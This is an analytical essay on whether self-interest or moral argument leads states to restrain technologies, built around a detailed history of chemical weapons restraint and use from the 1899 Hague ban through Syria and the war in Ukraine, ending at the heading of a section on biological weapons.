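# Self-interest and morality in persuading states to restrain technology

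## The two kinds of argument, and how to tell which one worked

Technology restraint is a state's decision, made alone or by agreement, to limit a technology it could have, or not to develop, keep, transfer or use it. The best-known examples are weapons. Most states have renounced poison gas and germ weapons, and a 1997 treaty banned antipersonnel mines for the states that joined it. States and scientists have also restrained civilian technologies. Governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and in 1974 molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms.

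People who want a government to restrain a technology can appeal to self-interest, arguing that restraint would leave the state safer, richer or better placed. They can also appeal to morality, arguing that the technology or its use is wrong because of what it does to people, whatever the state gains from it. Scholars disagree about which kind of argument has persuaded states in the past. This disagreement matters in practice because campaigners and scientists now use both kinds with governments about autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) and advanced AI.

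Official statements don't reliably show which argument worked. A defence minister who scraps a weapon that the generals had already written off will still talk about humanity in public. The reverse also happens but gets less notice. In a closed meeting, an official who thinks a weapon is wrong may speak only of budgets and retaliation, because those are the reasons colleagues will accept. A memo that mentions only self-interest is therefore weak evidence that self-interest drove the decision. *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), an article on political rhetoric, advises scholars to leave "unanswerable questions about actors' motives" alone and to study what actors say, in what contexts and to what audiences. Someone who has to persuade a government can't follow that advice completely, because they need to know which arguments changed what states did. Evidence can help answer that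 question, which is narrower than the question of what anyone privately felt.

### What each kind of argument contains

The plainest appeal to self-interest concerns military utility, meaning how much decision-makers think a weapon helps its user to win or deter. If they think it helps little, they lose little by giving it up. Some writers treat this as nearly the full explanation for restraint. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, quotes M. W. Royse's 1928 claim that the laws of war restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Price also notes that other writers find the ban on chemical weapons hard to reconcile with that view.

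A government may value a weapon highly and still fear having it used against its own side. Fear of retaliation supports reciprocity, in which each side holds back because the other does, and only as long as the other does. Strong states also worry that weaker enemies will use a cheap weapon to close the gap in power. The old prohibition on poison may have begun this way. One legal study that Price cites traces it to medieval monarchs, whose rivals often killed them through their food or drink. A ruler with an army had little to gain from a weapon that anyone with access to his food could use. States may also give up a weapon because it harms their own people, as when troops have to advance across mines their own side laid, or because of cost, including the price of a substitute.

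Appeals to morality are fewer. Some concern cruelty to soldiers, such as blinding them with a laser built for that purpose. Some concern harm to civilians, such as a farmer who steps on a mine years after the war. Others hold that letting a machine decide that a person dies violates human dignity, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. The same injury can support either a moral argument or one from self-interest. A government that counts its own wounded is reasoning from self-interest, while a campaigner who shows it photographs of someone else's wounded is appealing to morality.

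Appeals to reputation combine self-interest and morality. Stigma, the disgrace attached to a weapon and to those who use it, makes having the weapon politically damaging, and a government may give it up to avoid that damage without any moral conviction of its own. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that a "rogue state" loses trust and credibility abroad, and that citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, so a bad name abroad can weaken its hold on power at home. These are self-interested concerns, but they arise only if enough other people sincerely think the weapon is wrong.

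### The law of weapons and the CCW

Diplomats usually put moral objections to a weapon in legal terms. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning more injury than it takes to put soldiers out of action. It also requires distinction, which means attackers must aim at soldiers and military targets, not civilians, and may not use weapons that can't be aimed that way. The impulse behind such rules is very old. According to the foreword to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, ancient Greece and Rome forbade poisoned weapons, and the Hindu Laws of Manu prohibited poisoned or burning arrows.

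The idea of unnecessary suffering is partly moral and partly military, because it compares an injury with the military purpose it serves. In the eighteenth century the jurist Vattel defended the ban on poison by arguing that poison made war deadlier without giving either side an advantage, an objection to both its cruelty and its uselessness. A general who concedes that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering has partly conceded that the army can do without it. The principle of distinction between civilians and combatants leaves less room for this trade-off, and neither idea covers dignity directly.

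Both ideas appear in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty adopted in 1980 that founded the main forum for such disputes. Its full title refers to weapons deemed "excessively injurious" or having "indiscriminate effects", according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a page by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The CCW is a framework with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and its members can add more. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, says members review the treaty every five years.

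The CCW's members decide by consensus, so in practice one determined state can stop the rest. UNODA (2026) observes that UN disarmament talks have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons due* (2026) reports that the CCW's 128 parties failed in November 2026 to authorise negotiations on a treaty because the United States and Russia, among others, opposed them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" when Russia would not accept "negotiate". A state can also use its veto on procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*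 (Varella, 2024) recounts that Russia would confirm the rules for the 2024 meeting only if the others restricted observers' role, and the meeting went ahead informally.

The CCW adopts texts by consensus, so each text shows what its most reluctant member would accept. When a major power that had resisted a ban lets it through, something has changed in that government, and anyone trying to work out what moved it knows which date to look at.

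### How a moral argument could change what a state does

*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) distinguishes two ways people decide what to do. Under a logic of consequences, they compare the likely results of their options and pick the one that best serves their aims, knowing that others are doing the same. Under a logic of appropriateness, they work out what kind of situation they are in and do what someone in their position is supposed to do. A persuader therefore changes the incentives for someone who calculates, but offers someone who follows a rule a different reading of the situation or of who they are, for example by arguing that a civilised country does not use this technology.

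The two logics do not correspond exactly to the two appeals. "Mines kill children, so ban them" is a moral argument about consequences, and an army may follow a rule out of habit. March and Olsen also think that any particular action probably contains elements of both logics, and they suggest several ways the two may relate. One is that states follow whichever logic is clearer. When nobody can say how useful a weapon is but everybody knows what a decent state does, states are more likely to follow the rule, and the reverse is also true. If that is right, moral arguments should do best against weapons whose military value is in doubt. But self-interest would also favor restraint in those cases, which makes it hard to tell which argument worked. Another possibility is that states' reasons change over time. They enter an arrangement because it benefits them, grow used to it, and eventually keep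 it because they see it as part of who they are. Self-interest could then explain why states signed a ban, and morality why they still kept it decades later.

A norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. Finnemore and Sikkink describe its spread as a life cycle. Campaigners begin by persuading a few governments. Once a critical mass has joined, a cascade follows in which other governments sign up quickly and with little pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. In the last stage, nobody argues about the norm any more. Their clearest numbers are for women's suffrage. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted the norm. It also matters which states accept it, because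 a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. France and Britain both made landmines, so when they came to support a ban in mid-1997, their support probably mattered more than that of two ordinary states.

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. Many never do. The 98 states in the autonomous weapons count are well over a third of the world's total, but the United States and Russia are critical states by any definition. Scholars also disagree about how a norm's content affects its spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report Keck and Sikkink's claim that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Price's work on chemical weapons suggests otherwise, since gas is no more terrible than other weapons that states still use freely, so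 its special status must come from its history. The norm against gas is the usual example of a taboo, a norm so strong that people refuse to break it and don't weigh the advantages and disadvantages first.

Moral arguments can also change what a government does without persuading it. In rhetorical entrapment, others hold a government to principles it has professed. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) developed this idea to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. Judged by members' interests alone, enlargement should have stalled. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment. The applicants had almost no bargaining power, because trade with the Union made up roughly 40 to 65 percent of most applicants' total trade, while trade with them made up 5 percent or less of the Union's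 external trade. But the Union had described itself from the start as a community of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement reminded the reluctant members of this, and those members could not openly object without losing credibility. The accession process began in March 1998.

This works only if a government has already endorsed the principle, sincerely or not, others expose the gap between its words and its conduct, and it cares about its standing with them. The government can still try to escape by reinterpreting the principle or citing a rival one, though a clear principle leaves less room for this. Schimmelfennig insists that opponents who fall silent have not come to agree and still have the same interests. He also admits that he has no direct evidence of what anyone was thinking.

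This may not carry over well to weapons, because the European Union is an unusually close community. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) ask whether shaming still works when governments no longer share liberal principles. One contributor, Ulrich Sedelmeier, examined vetoes against countries seeking to join the Union or NATO and found that the theory predicts well only to the extent that members feel bound by the group's norms. Another, Thomas Risse, replies that even autocrats have to justify themselves to some audience. On the more recent debate about admitting Ukraine, The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* concludes that the trap deepens the commitment of those already inclined to agree but does not convert sceptics.

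### A decision rule, for illustration

Arithmetic can show when moral considerations decide whether a state keeps a weapon. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. Let B be the weapon's benefit to the state, after subtracting its price and any harm to the state's own people. Let L be the loss the state suffers if its rivals have the weapon. Let q, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the state's own restraint makes its rivals abstain. Let M be the moral and reputational disadvantage of keeping the weapon.

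Suppose that rivals are sure to have the weapon if the state keeps it. Keeping it then yields B − M − L. Giving it up yields −(1 − q)L, because restraint removes only a fraction q of the danger. Giving it up is better when

qL + M > B.

If B = 10, q = 0.3 and L = 20, then qL is 6, which is less than B, so self-interest alone is not enough. The state gives up the weapon only if M is more than 4. If a war or a new rival raises B to 15, M has to be more than 9.

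| B | qL | M | qL + M | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | keeps the weapon |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 11 | gives it up |
| 15 | 6 | 5 | 11 | keeps it |
| 15 | 6 | 10 | 16 | gives it up |

M decides the outcome only when B lies between qL and qL + M. If the weapon had been worth 5, the state would have dropped it without moral pressure, and any moral language at the signing would not have affected the decision. The middle rows show how a moral argument can be decisive in one decade and fail in the next even though nobody's moral views have changed. Inspections could also lead the state to give up the weapon. If they raised q to 0.8, qL would be 16, enough to outweigh even the higher benefit with M at zero.

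The rule is biased because it treats morality as one more factor to weigh, whereas a taboo keeps states from considering the option at all. The terms also aren't independent, since a stigma that rivals share raises q as well as M. And an analyst can explain any act of restraint by assuming a large enough M, so the evidence for M has to come from something other than the outcome.

### Five tests

Five tests can supply that evidence, and they apply equally to all six historical cases: chemical weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA, ozone-depleting chemicals, blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. They are a modest form of process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from records to find out what caused it.

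Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a government changed its position just after its military downgraded the weapon, or after a cheap substitute appeared, self-interest is the likelier cause. If the military assessment stayed the same while a campaign grew or allies changed sides, moral pressure is the likelier cause. Timing can also help distinguish governments that were persuaded from those that followed others. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) finds that the campaign against mines persuaded some governments, while others emulated their peers under social pressure. The persuaded governments would probably move early, and the emulators once many others were moving. But interests and campaigns often shift in the same year, which makes their effects hard to separate by timing.

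Comparing private with public reasons takes longer, since the files may stay closed for decades. A moral argument in a confidential paper, where there was no public audience to impress, deserves more weight than the same argument in a speech. The absence of a moral argument from such a paper deserves less weight than its presence, because officials adjust their language to suit their colleagues.

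Opponents' concessions are often more telling than supporters' claims. The American delegation at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 refused to accept a ban on gas shells, yet one of its members complained of a disposition to "attach odium" to the American view. He had no sympathy for the norm, but his complaint acknowledged that it existed. The anti-mine campaigners Price describes got further by reversing the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain why they needed mines. An opponent who stops defending a weapon and argues only about wording and delay has conceded something, though on Schimmelfennig's account they may have fallen silent without changing their mind.

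The exemptions a state demands show where its interests lie. A government that accepts a ban everywhere except on the one border where it expects to fight has given a rough estimate of B. Finnemore and Sikkink draw the opposite lesson from similar evidence. They argue that the United States acknowledged the norm when it explained at length why it had to keep mines in Korea, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Both readings can be true, because the explanation is evidence that a norm existed even if the exemption shows that it did not prevail in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish a norm's existence from its effect on behaviour.

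The hardest test is whether a state still abstains once the weapon becomes useful. Restraint towards a useless weapon fits every theory, so it supports none. When a war or a new threat raises B and the state still abstains, either fear of retaliation or something like M must explain its restraint, and the other tests may show which. When a state leaves the ban instead, as several European states on or near Russia's border did with the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026, its moral objection counted for less than the new benefit, whatever its government sincerely believed when it joined.

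## Chemical weapons: from the 1899 ban to the present

States have probably faced that test more often with poison gas than with any other weapon they have banned. Delegates outlawed gas shells in 1899, before anyone had a working one. By 1915 European armies were gassing each other, but most of the same governments left their gas in storage during the far more destructive war that began in 1939. Chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances instead of blast or fragments. Chlorine chokes, mustard gas burns skin and lungs, and nerve agents such as sarin disrupt the nerves that control breathing.

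### The ban of 1899

The first agreement, made at the 1899 Hague peace conference, was narrow. Governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the ICRC, applied only in wars between the parties and stopped applying if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

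*The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900) records that the United States cast the only vote against the ban and that Britain made its vote conditional on unanimity. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, gave three reasons for refusing. First, nobody had a working gas shell, so delegates could not know whether it would win battles or cause needless injury. Second, critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous, yet armed forces now used both without scruple. Third, it was illogical to object to asphyxiating men with gas when everyone accepted sinking a warship at midnight and drowning four or five hundred sailors.

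Mahan argued largely from moral consistency. Washington's instructions to him relied more on self-interest. According to Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, a US Army history, Secretary of State John Hay told Mahan that the government should not restrict American inventiveness or give up a weapon that might prove more humane and more effective than those it had. Hay may have meant what he said about humaneness, since he said it in instructions and not in a speech, but he wanted to protect a military option.

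The other governments agreed, probably because they gave up so little by doing so. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that delegates at a grand conference wanted some result to show, and that it was easy to give up a weapon nobody yet had. Their other votes support this reading. A committee voted twenty to two to ban bullets that expand in the body, with Britain and the United States against. British troops already carried such bullets. The British delegates declared full support for the humanitarian principle, but Sir John Ardagh said the army's older bullet could not stop a cavalry charge or "a rush of fanatics".

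The Dutch delegate Karnebeek then appealed to British self-interest in a private meeting. He said that the ban would not bind Britain in colonial wars, because its enemies there would not be parties to it, and that Dutch troops found ordinary bullets better at piercing jungle cover. That failed as well. London and Washington also promptly rejected, by cable, limits on naval guns and armour. Britain voted on humanitarian grounds only for a ban on a weapon it did not have.

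### How the ban failed in 1915

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and the German high command asked chemists in Berlin for an agent that might break the deadlock. Heller reports that the army's only guideline was to get round the Hague declaration. The designers put an explosive charge in the gas shell, so that spreading gas was no longer its sole object. In January 1915 German guns fired 18,000 of these shells at Russian positions, with almost no effect, because the liquid did not vaporise in the cold. The chemist Fritz Haber then suggested releasing chlorine from commercial cylinders, which were not projectiles.

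On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops attacked with 168 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders. Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap more than four miles wide, but the Germans had treated the attack as an experiment and had no reserves ready to exploit it. The British and French governments hesitated to retaliate with gas because Germany had the stronger chemical industry and they feared a wider gas war. The British cabinet agreed to retaliate when its field commander reported that troops without gas would lose morale. France followed for much the same reason. Gas killed over ninety thousand people in the war and injured a million, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022).

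The German army's efforts to stay within the letter of the ban are evidence that its officers knew of the norm and thought an open breach would harm them. They evidently did not expect much harm, since using a redesigned shell and gas cylinders was enough to settle their doubts. After Ypres, reciprocity worked against restraint, because each side's attacks gave the other a reason to continue.

Price nevertheless thinks the 1899 declaration had a lasting effect. Critics condemned gas even when soldiers used it on other soldiers, whereas they condemned other weapons for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians or shipwrecked sailors. Price attributes this difference largely to governments having outlawed gas shells before the war.

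### The Geneva Protocol and the American Senate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war by any means, which closed the loopholes that Haber and his colleagues had found. It left states free to make and store gas. Most governments also attached reservations under which the Protocol would no longer bind them towards any power that violated it. These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first, as *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* notes, and armies could accept that promise while keeping all their gas shells.

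The United States signed the Protocol, but the Senate did not approve it. In 1922 the Senate had approved without a dissenting vote a treaty that banned gas and also dealt with submarines, but the treaty never came into force because France did not ratify it. By the time the Protocol reached the Senate floor in 1926, the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups, chemists and chemical manufacturers had organised to lobby against it. Its supporters could not find a two-thirds majority, so they sent it back to committee without a vote.

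The opponents had a moral argument as well as a military one. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, declared in 1926 that soldiers' experience had shown gas to be "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" and the most effective at ending a war. The British strategist Liddell Hart, who had been gassed himself, also thought it more humane than conventional weapons. General Amos Fries of the Chemical Warfare Service had earlier recommended that the United States accept only a ban on gassing cities and noncombatants, the same limit that applied to bombs and shells.

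The clearest change between 1922 and 1926 was in the lobbying, and the Chemical Warfare Service had its own survival at stake. Gas had not become more useful or less horrible. A moral argument that had met no resistance in 1922 failed once people with something to lose opposed it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) still described it as reasonable to expect nations to go on using gas. Long after the war, Major Joseph Kelly wrote in *Gas Warfare in International Law* that the United States did not consider itself bound by any treaty against toxic chemical agents. The United States joined the Protocol only in 1975, six years after President Nixon's 1969 review of chemical and biological weapons.

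### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Almost everyone expected gas attacks in 1939. Britain issued masks to its civilians, and the major powers typically stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet none of the major armies made gas part of its campaign in Europe. The German state murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use it against Allied armies or cities.

Fear of retaliation explains a good deal of this, and Price accepts that it was largely what restrained Hitler. British files also support this explanation. In a private paper of July 1944, Winston Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider using gas on Germany, and told them it was absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the previous war. The chiefs advised against it, mainly because they expected retaliation and doubted that gas would be decisive. Because Churchill was writing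 privately, his rejection of the moral argument is good evidence of what he thought.

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation does not by itself explain why states have refrained from using gas. Price adds that in scores of wars a state with chemical weapons fought an enemy that could not reply in kind, and still did not use them. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and the American general Alden Waitt had called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese troops in caves. President Roosevelt strongly opposed using it, but his death removed that obstacle, and racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public. (*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 army survey of enlisted men in Hawaii.) Price suspects that luck was part of the reason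 the United States did not use gas, and that President Truman might have used it if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

Scholars have offered three further explanations. Price attributes the restraint to a stigma that each generation inherited from the one before. Civilians were rarely exposed to gas in the First World War and were not exposed to it in the air raids of the Second, so they never got used to it as they did to bombing. Restraint that began for other reasons then became a reason for further restraint. At a Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it. According to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, nobody present knew why Germany had held back.

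In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro argued that military organisations prepare for the kind of war they already believe in, and that gas did not fit most officers' plans. The strongest part of his argument is the comparison with submarines. The same governments had agreed not to sink merchant ships without warning but soon broke that rule, so a legal ban can't have been enough to produce restraint. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that Germany's army and chemists had no qualms about gas. But many of their newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, and early conventional victories, a growing shortage of raw materials and fear of Allied retaliation led Germany to give gas less priority.

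These two explanations overlap more than they appear to. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cites a study by two Germans, published by the US Army's Chemical Corps in 1956, as evidence that Germany gave gas low priority partly because of legal restraints. If so, stigma helped cause the unreadiness that Legro describes. But Germans explaining the war to their former enemies had an obvious motive to mention their respect for law, so the study is weak evidence against Legro's finding that the Germans had no qualms.

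The third explanation does not involve morality. In ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that states gave up gas because it does little for a modern army compared with high explosive. A mask and protective suit cost about $500 to $600 per soldier, less than a rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also takes enormous quantities to work. When members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed twelve people, and an army can't count on its enemy being so tightly packed. Modern armies also try to win by moving faster than the enemy can respond, and ground soaked in mustard gas slows the side that wants to cross it.

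Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation held anyone back in a war of national survival. With German troops close to Moscow, Stalin would surely have used gas if he had thought it could bring victory. But a weapon that does little on average can still be valuable at a particular moment. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach might have lost the Allies their foothold in Normandy, yet Germany did not use gas there.

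Price's more basic objection is that armies usually improve a weapon by using it and learning where it helps, and the stigma interrupted that process for gas. If this is right, gas is partly useless because states banned it. But according to Devereaux, both superpowers stockpiled gas during the Cold War, spent decades looking for a good use for it, and concluded that explosives or nuclear weapons did every job better. This is strong evidence against Price's objection for the years after 1945, but weaker evidence for the 1930s, when armies were deciding how much gas to make and the search had barely begun.

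### Four wars in which armies used gas

The explanations are easier to tell apart in the wars where one side used gas. Legro studied the great powers of the Second World War, and Devereaux does not discuss Ethiopia or China, so parts of the table extend their reasoning to wars they did not analyse.

| War | If stigma decides (Price) | If military organisation decides (Legro) | If military utility decides (Devereaux) |
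|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Restraint, unless Italians think the rule protects only "civilised" enemies | Use, if Italian forces had already built gas into their plans | No need for gas if Italy's army is modern; use if it is not |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Restraint, with the same exception | Similar conduct towards Chinese and American troops | Use against troops without protection |
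| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Restraint, or use followed by disgrace | Use, if the Iraqi army had prepared for it | Use by a struggling army against a badly equipped one |
| Syrian civil war, from 2011 | Restraint, or use followed by disgrace | Use, if the Syrian army had prepared for it | Use in sieges, against people without masks |

The stigma against chemical weapons did not stop Italian aircraft from attacking Ethiopians with mustard gas, although both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol. Italian officials denied the attacks or called them reprisals for atrocities, which suggests that they knew the norm and feared the consequences of breaking it. Price can also point to the idea that such rules applied among "civilised" nations. Karnebeek relied on this idea in 1899 when he assured the British that a ban would leave them free in what he called savage warfare. But if stigma can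 explain both restraint towards Europeans and the use of gas against Africans, it can explain almost any outcome, unless Italian records show that officers reasoned this way.

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia is also hard to square with Devereaux's argument. He argues that strong armies don't use gas against weak ones, because they can win without it, but Italy had far more aircraft, tanks and artillery than Ethiopia. He could reply that Italy had modern equipment without a modern way of fighting, a distinction he makes about Iraq. To test that reply, historians would need a measure of Italian competence that did not depend on whether Italy used gas.

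Japan's conduct is the strongest evidence against Legro's explanation. The Japanese army used gas repeatedly in China, where few soldiers had masks and nobody could retaliate in kind, but did not adopt it against the Americans. An organisation's habits should not change so much from one enemy to another. Part of the difference is that gas was less useful against American troops, who had protection. Fear of retaliation explains the rest at least as well, since Roosevelt had publicly threatened in 1942 to retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China or other allies.

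The Iran-Iraq war fits Devereaux's argument best. Iraq turned to gas when its attempt at mobile warfare failed, first to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to open the way for its own attacks. Some Iranian units did not have enough rifles, let alone chemical protection. The stigma did not restrain Iraq, and it led to little punishment because the Reagan administration played the attacks down. Price concedes that a taboo lasts only if someone enforces it. When Iraq faced an American-led coalition in 1991, one military intelligence officer expected chemical warfare "probably from the very first hour", but Iraq did not use gas. The coalition's soldiers had masks and its governments had threatened severe retaliation, so the case does not show whether the masks or the threats mattered more.

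Devereaux's argument can explain why President Bashar al-Assad's army used gas in Syria. The army was weak and fought long sieges, and its alternative to gas was often a barrel filled with explosives and scrap metal. The argument is much less useful for explaining the foreign reaction. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013 and brought the United States close to war, when more than 100,000 earlier deaths had not. Explosives were killing more Syrians than gas was, so governments must have been responding to the kind of weapon, as Price would expect.

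Military utility and fear of retaliation together predict fairly well who used gas and against whom. Stigma better predicts what other governments did afterwards. Legro's argument is most convincing for the years before a war, when officers decide what to build and train for.

### How the United States gave up retaliation

Until 1991 the United States kept chemical weapons so that it could retaliate in kind. On 13 May that year President George H. W. Bush announced that it would give up using them for any reason, including retaliation, once a global convention came into force. He also dropped the American demand to keep a small part of the stockpile until every state with a chemical weapons capability had joined the convention.

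The timing points mainly to self-interest. Less than three months earlier, the coalition had defeated a chemically armed Iraq with conventional weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stocks. The United States therefore gave up little and removed an obstacle to a treaty that would take gas away from weaker states. Price notes that people saw gas as a future weapon of the powerful around 1900, but as a weapon of the weak by the end of the century. Stigma had also made gas harder to keep. In 1990 the army removed its gas shells from West Germany, where they had become a political burden.

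The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the Protocol. It bans making, possessing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect member states. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco attributes the Convention's strength to the combination of monitoring and near-universal condemnation.

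The US Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force. Supporters relied heavily on self-interest. They argued that the army was destroying its gas anyway, so the treaty would oblige other countries to do the same, and that intelligence agencies would learn more about foreign programmes from inspections. The chemical industry had helped to defeat the Protocol in 1926, but it now lobbied for the Convention because the treaty restricts trade with non-members, and manufacturers estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales.

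Senator Jesse Helms led the opposition. He and his allies argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, that the most dangerous states would not join, and that the treaty's provisions on sharing chemical technology would help countries such as Iran. Unlike opponents in the 1920s, hardly anyone claimed that gas was humane or that American forces needed it. The norm against chemical weapons had narrowed the debate to whether this treaty would work. Supporters won the last votes they needed partly by accepting 28 conditions on matters such as verification and cost.

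### Syria's accession under threat of force

Syria stayed outside the Convention for twenty years. Price reports that it and other Middle Eastern governments claimed a right to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent until Israel gave up its suspected nuclear arsenal. After the sarin attack in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened airstrikes, and Syria joined the Convention within weeks. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) says Syria joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid the strikes. The Security Council then unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to declare all its chemical weapons and destroy them under international supervision, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

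Assad's government changed course because keeping the whole stockpile had suddenly become dangerous. It had used gas only weeks earlier, and nothing suggests that anyone persuaded Assad that this was wrong. Moral argument contributed indirectly, since the norm gave other governments a reason to make the threat. As President Obama said, "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line". Price thinks that was largely true, but that the outcome would have been very different if Obama had played down the attack, as Reagan played down chemical attacks in the 1980s.

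The threat achieved a great deal, but not full compliance. International teams removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, and investigators later established that Assad's government had kept and used sarin, chlorine and mustard gas during the war. OPCW (2026) reported in February that inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. A government that gives up a weapon only to avoid an attack has a strong reason to hide some of it, and to use it again once the danger seems past.

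Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy Syria's remaining chemical weapons. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that UN officials briefing the Security Council have welcomed the new government's cooperation. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026).

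OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, as the organisation's head told its members in November (*OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). This was the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Late that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

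Syria's new government has both moral and self-interested reasons to destroy the weapons. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, calls their destruction part of justice for the Syrians who suffered from them. The government also needs foreign goodwill, and it loses little by destroying old bombs left by a former enemy. But Katoub says in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. Airstrikes and regional fighting have complicated the search, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026.

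### Empty stockpiles and the war in Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons at a depot in Kentucky. The OPCW then confirmed that the Convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, some 72,000 tonnes of agent. Devereaux, writing before that work ended, treated the dismantling as the best evidence that military utility explains which weapons states give up. The United States and Russia refused to join the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which they expected to need, yet they gave up their ability to wage chemical war. The argument is strong, but leaking old shells also endanger people living nearby, which gave both governments another reason to get rid of them.

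The war in Ukraine has since tested Devereaux's argument, because much of it is the static trench fighting in which he thinks gas remains useful. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used it. In May 2024 the United States had accused Russia of using both CS and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russia's use of chemical weapons was growing. According to these accounts, Russian troops use the chemicals to drive soldiers out of trenches and dugouts so that conventional weapons can kill them.

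Russia denies the accusations. Its leaders responded similarly after the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. President Putin publicly supported the norm against chemical weapons while officials denied that there had been an attack. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy reports that half of Russians doubted Navalny had been poisoned. If the accusations about Ukraine are right, the norm did not stop Russia's military from using gas when it found gas useful on a static front, though the stigma still gave the government a reason to lie about it.

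## Biological weapons: the American renunciation of 1969

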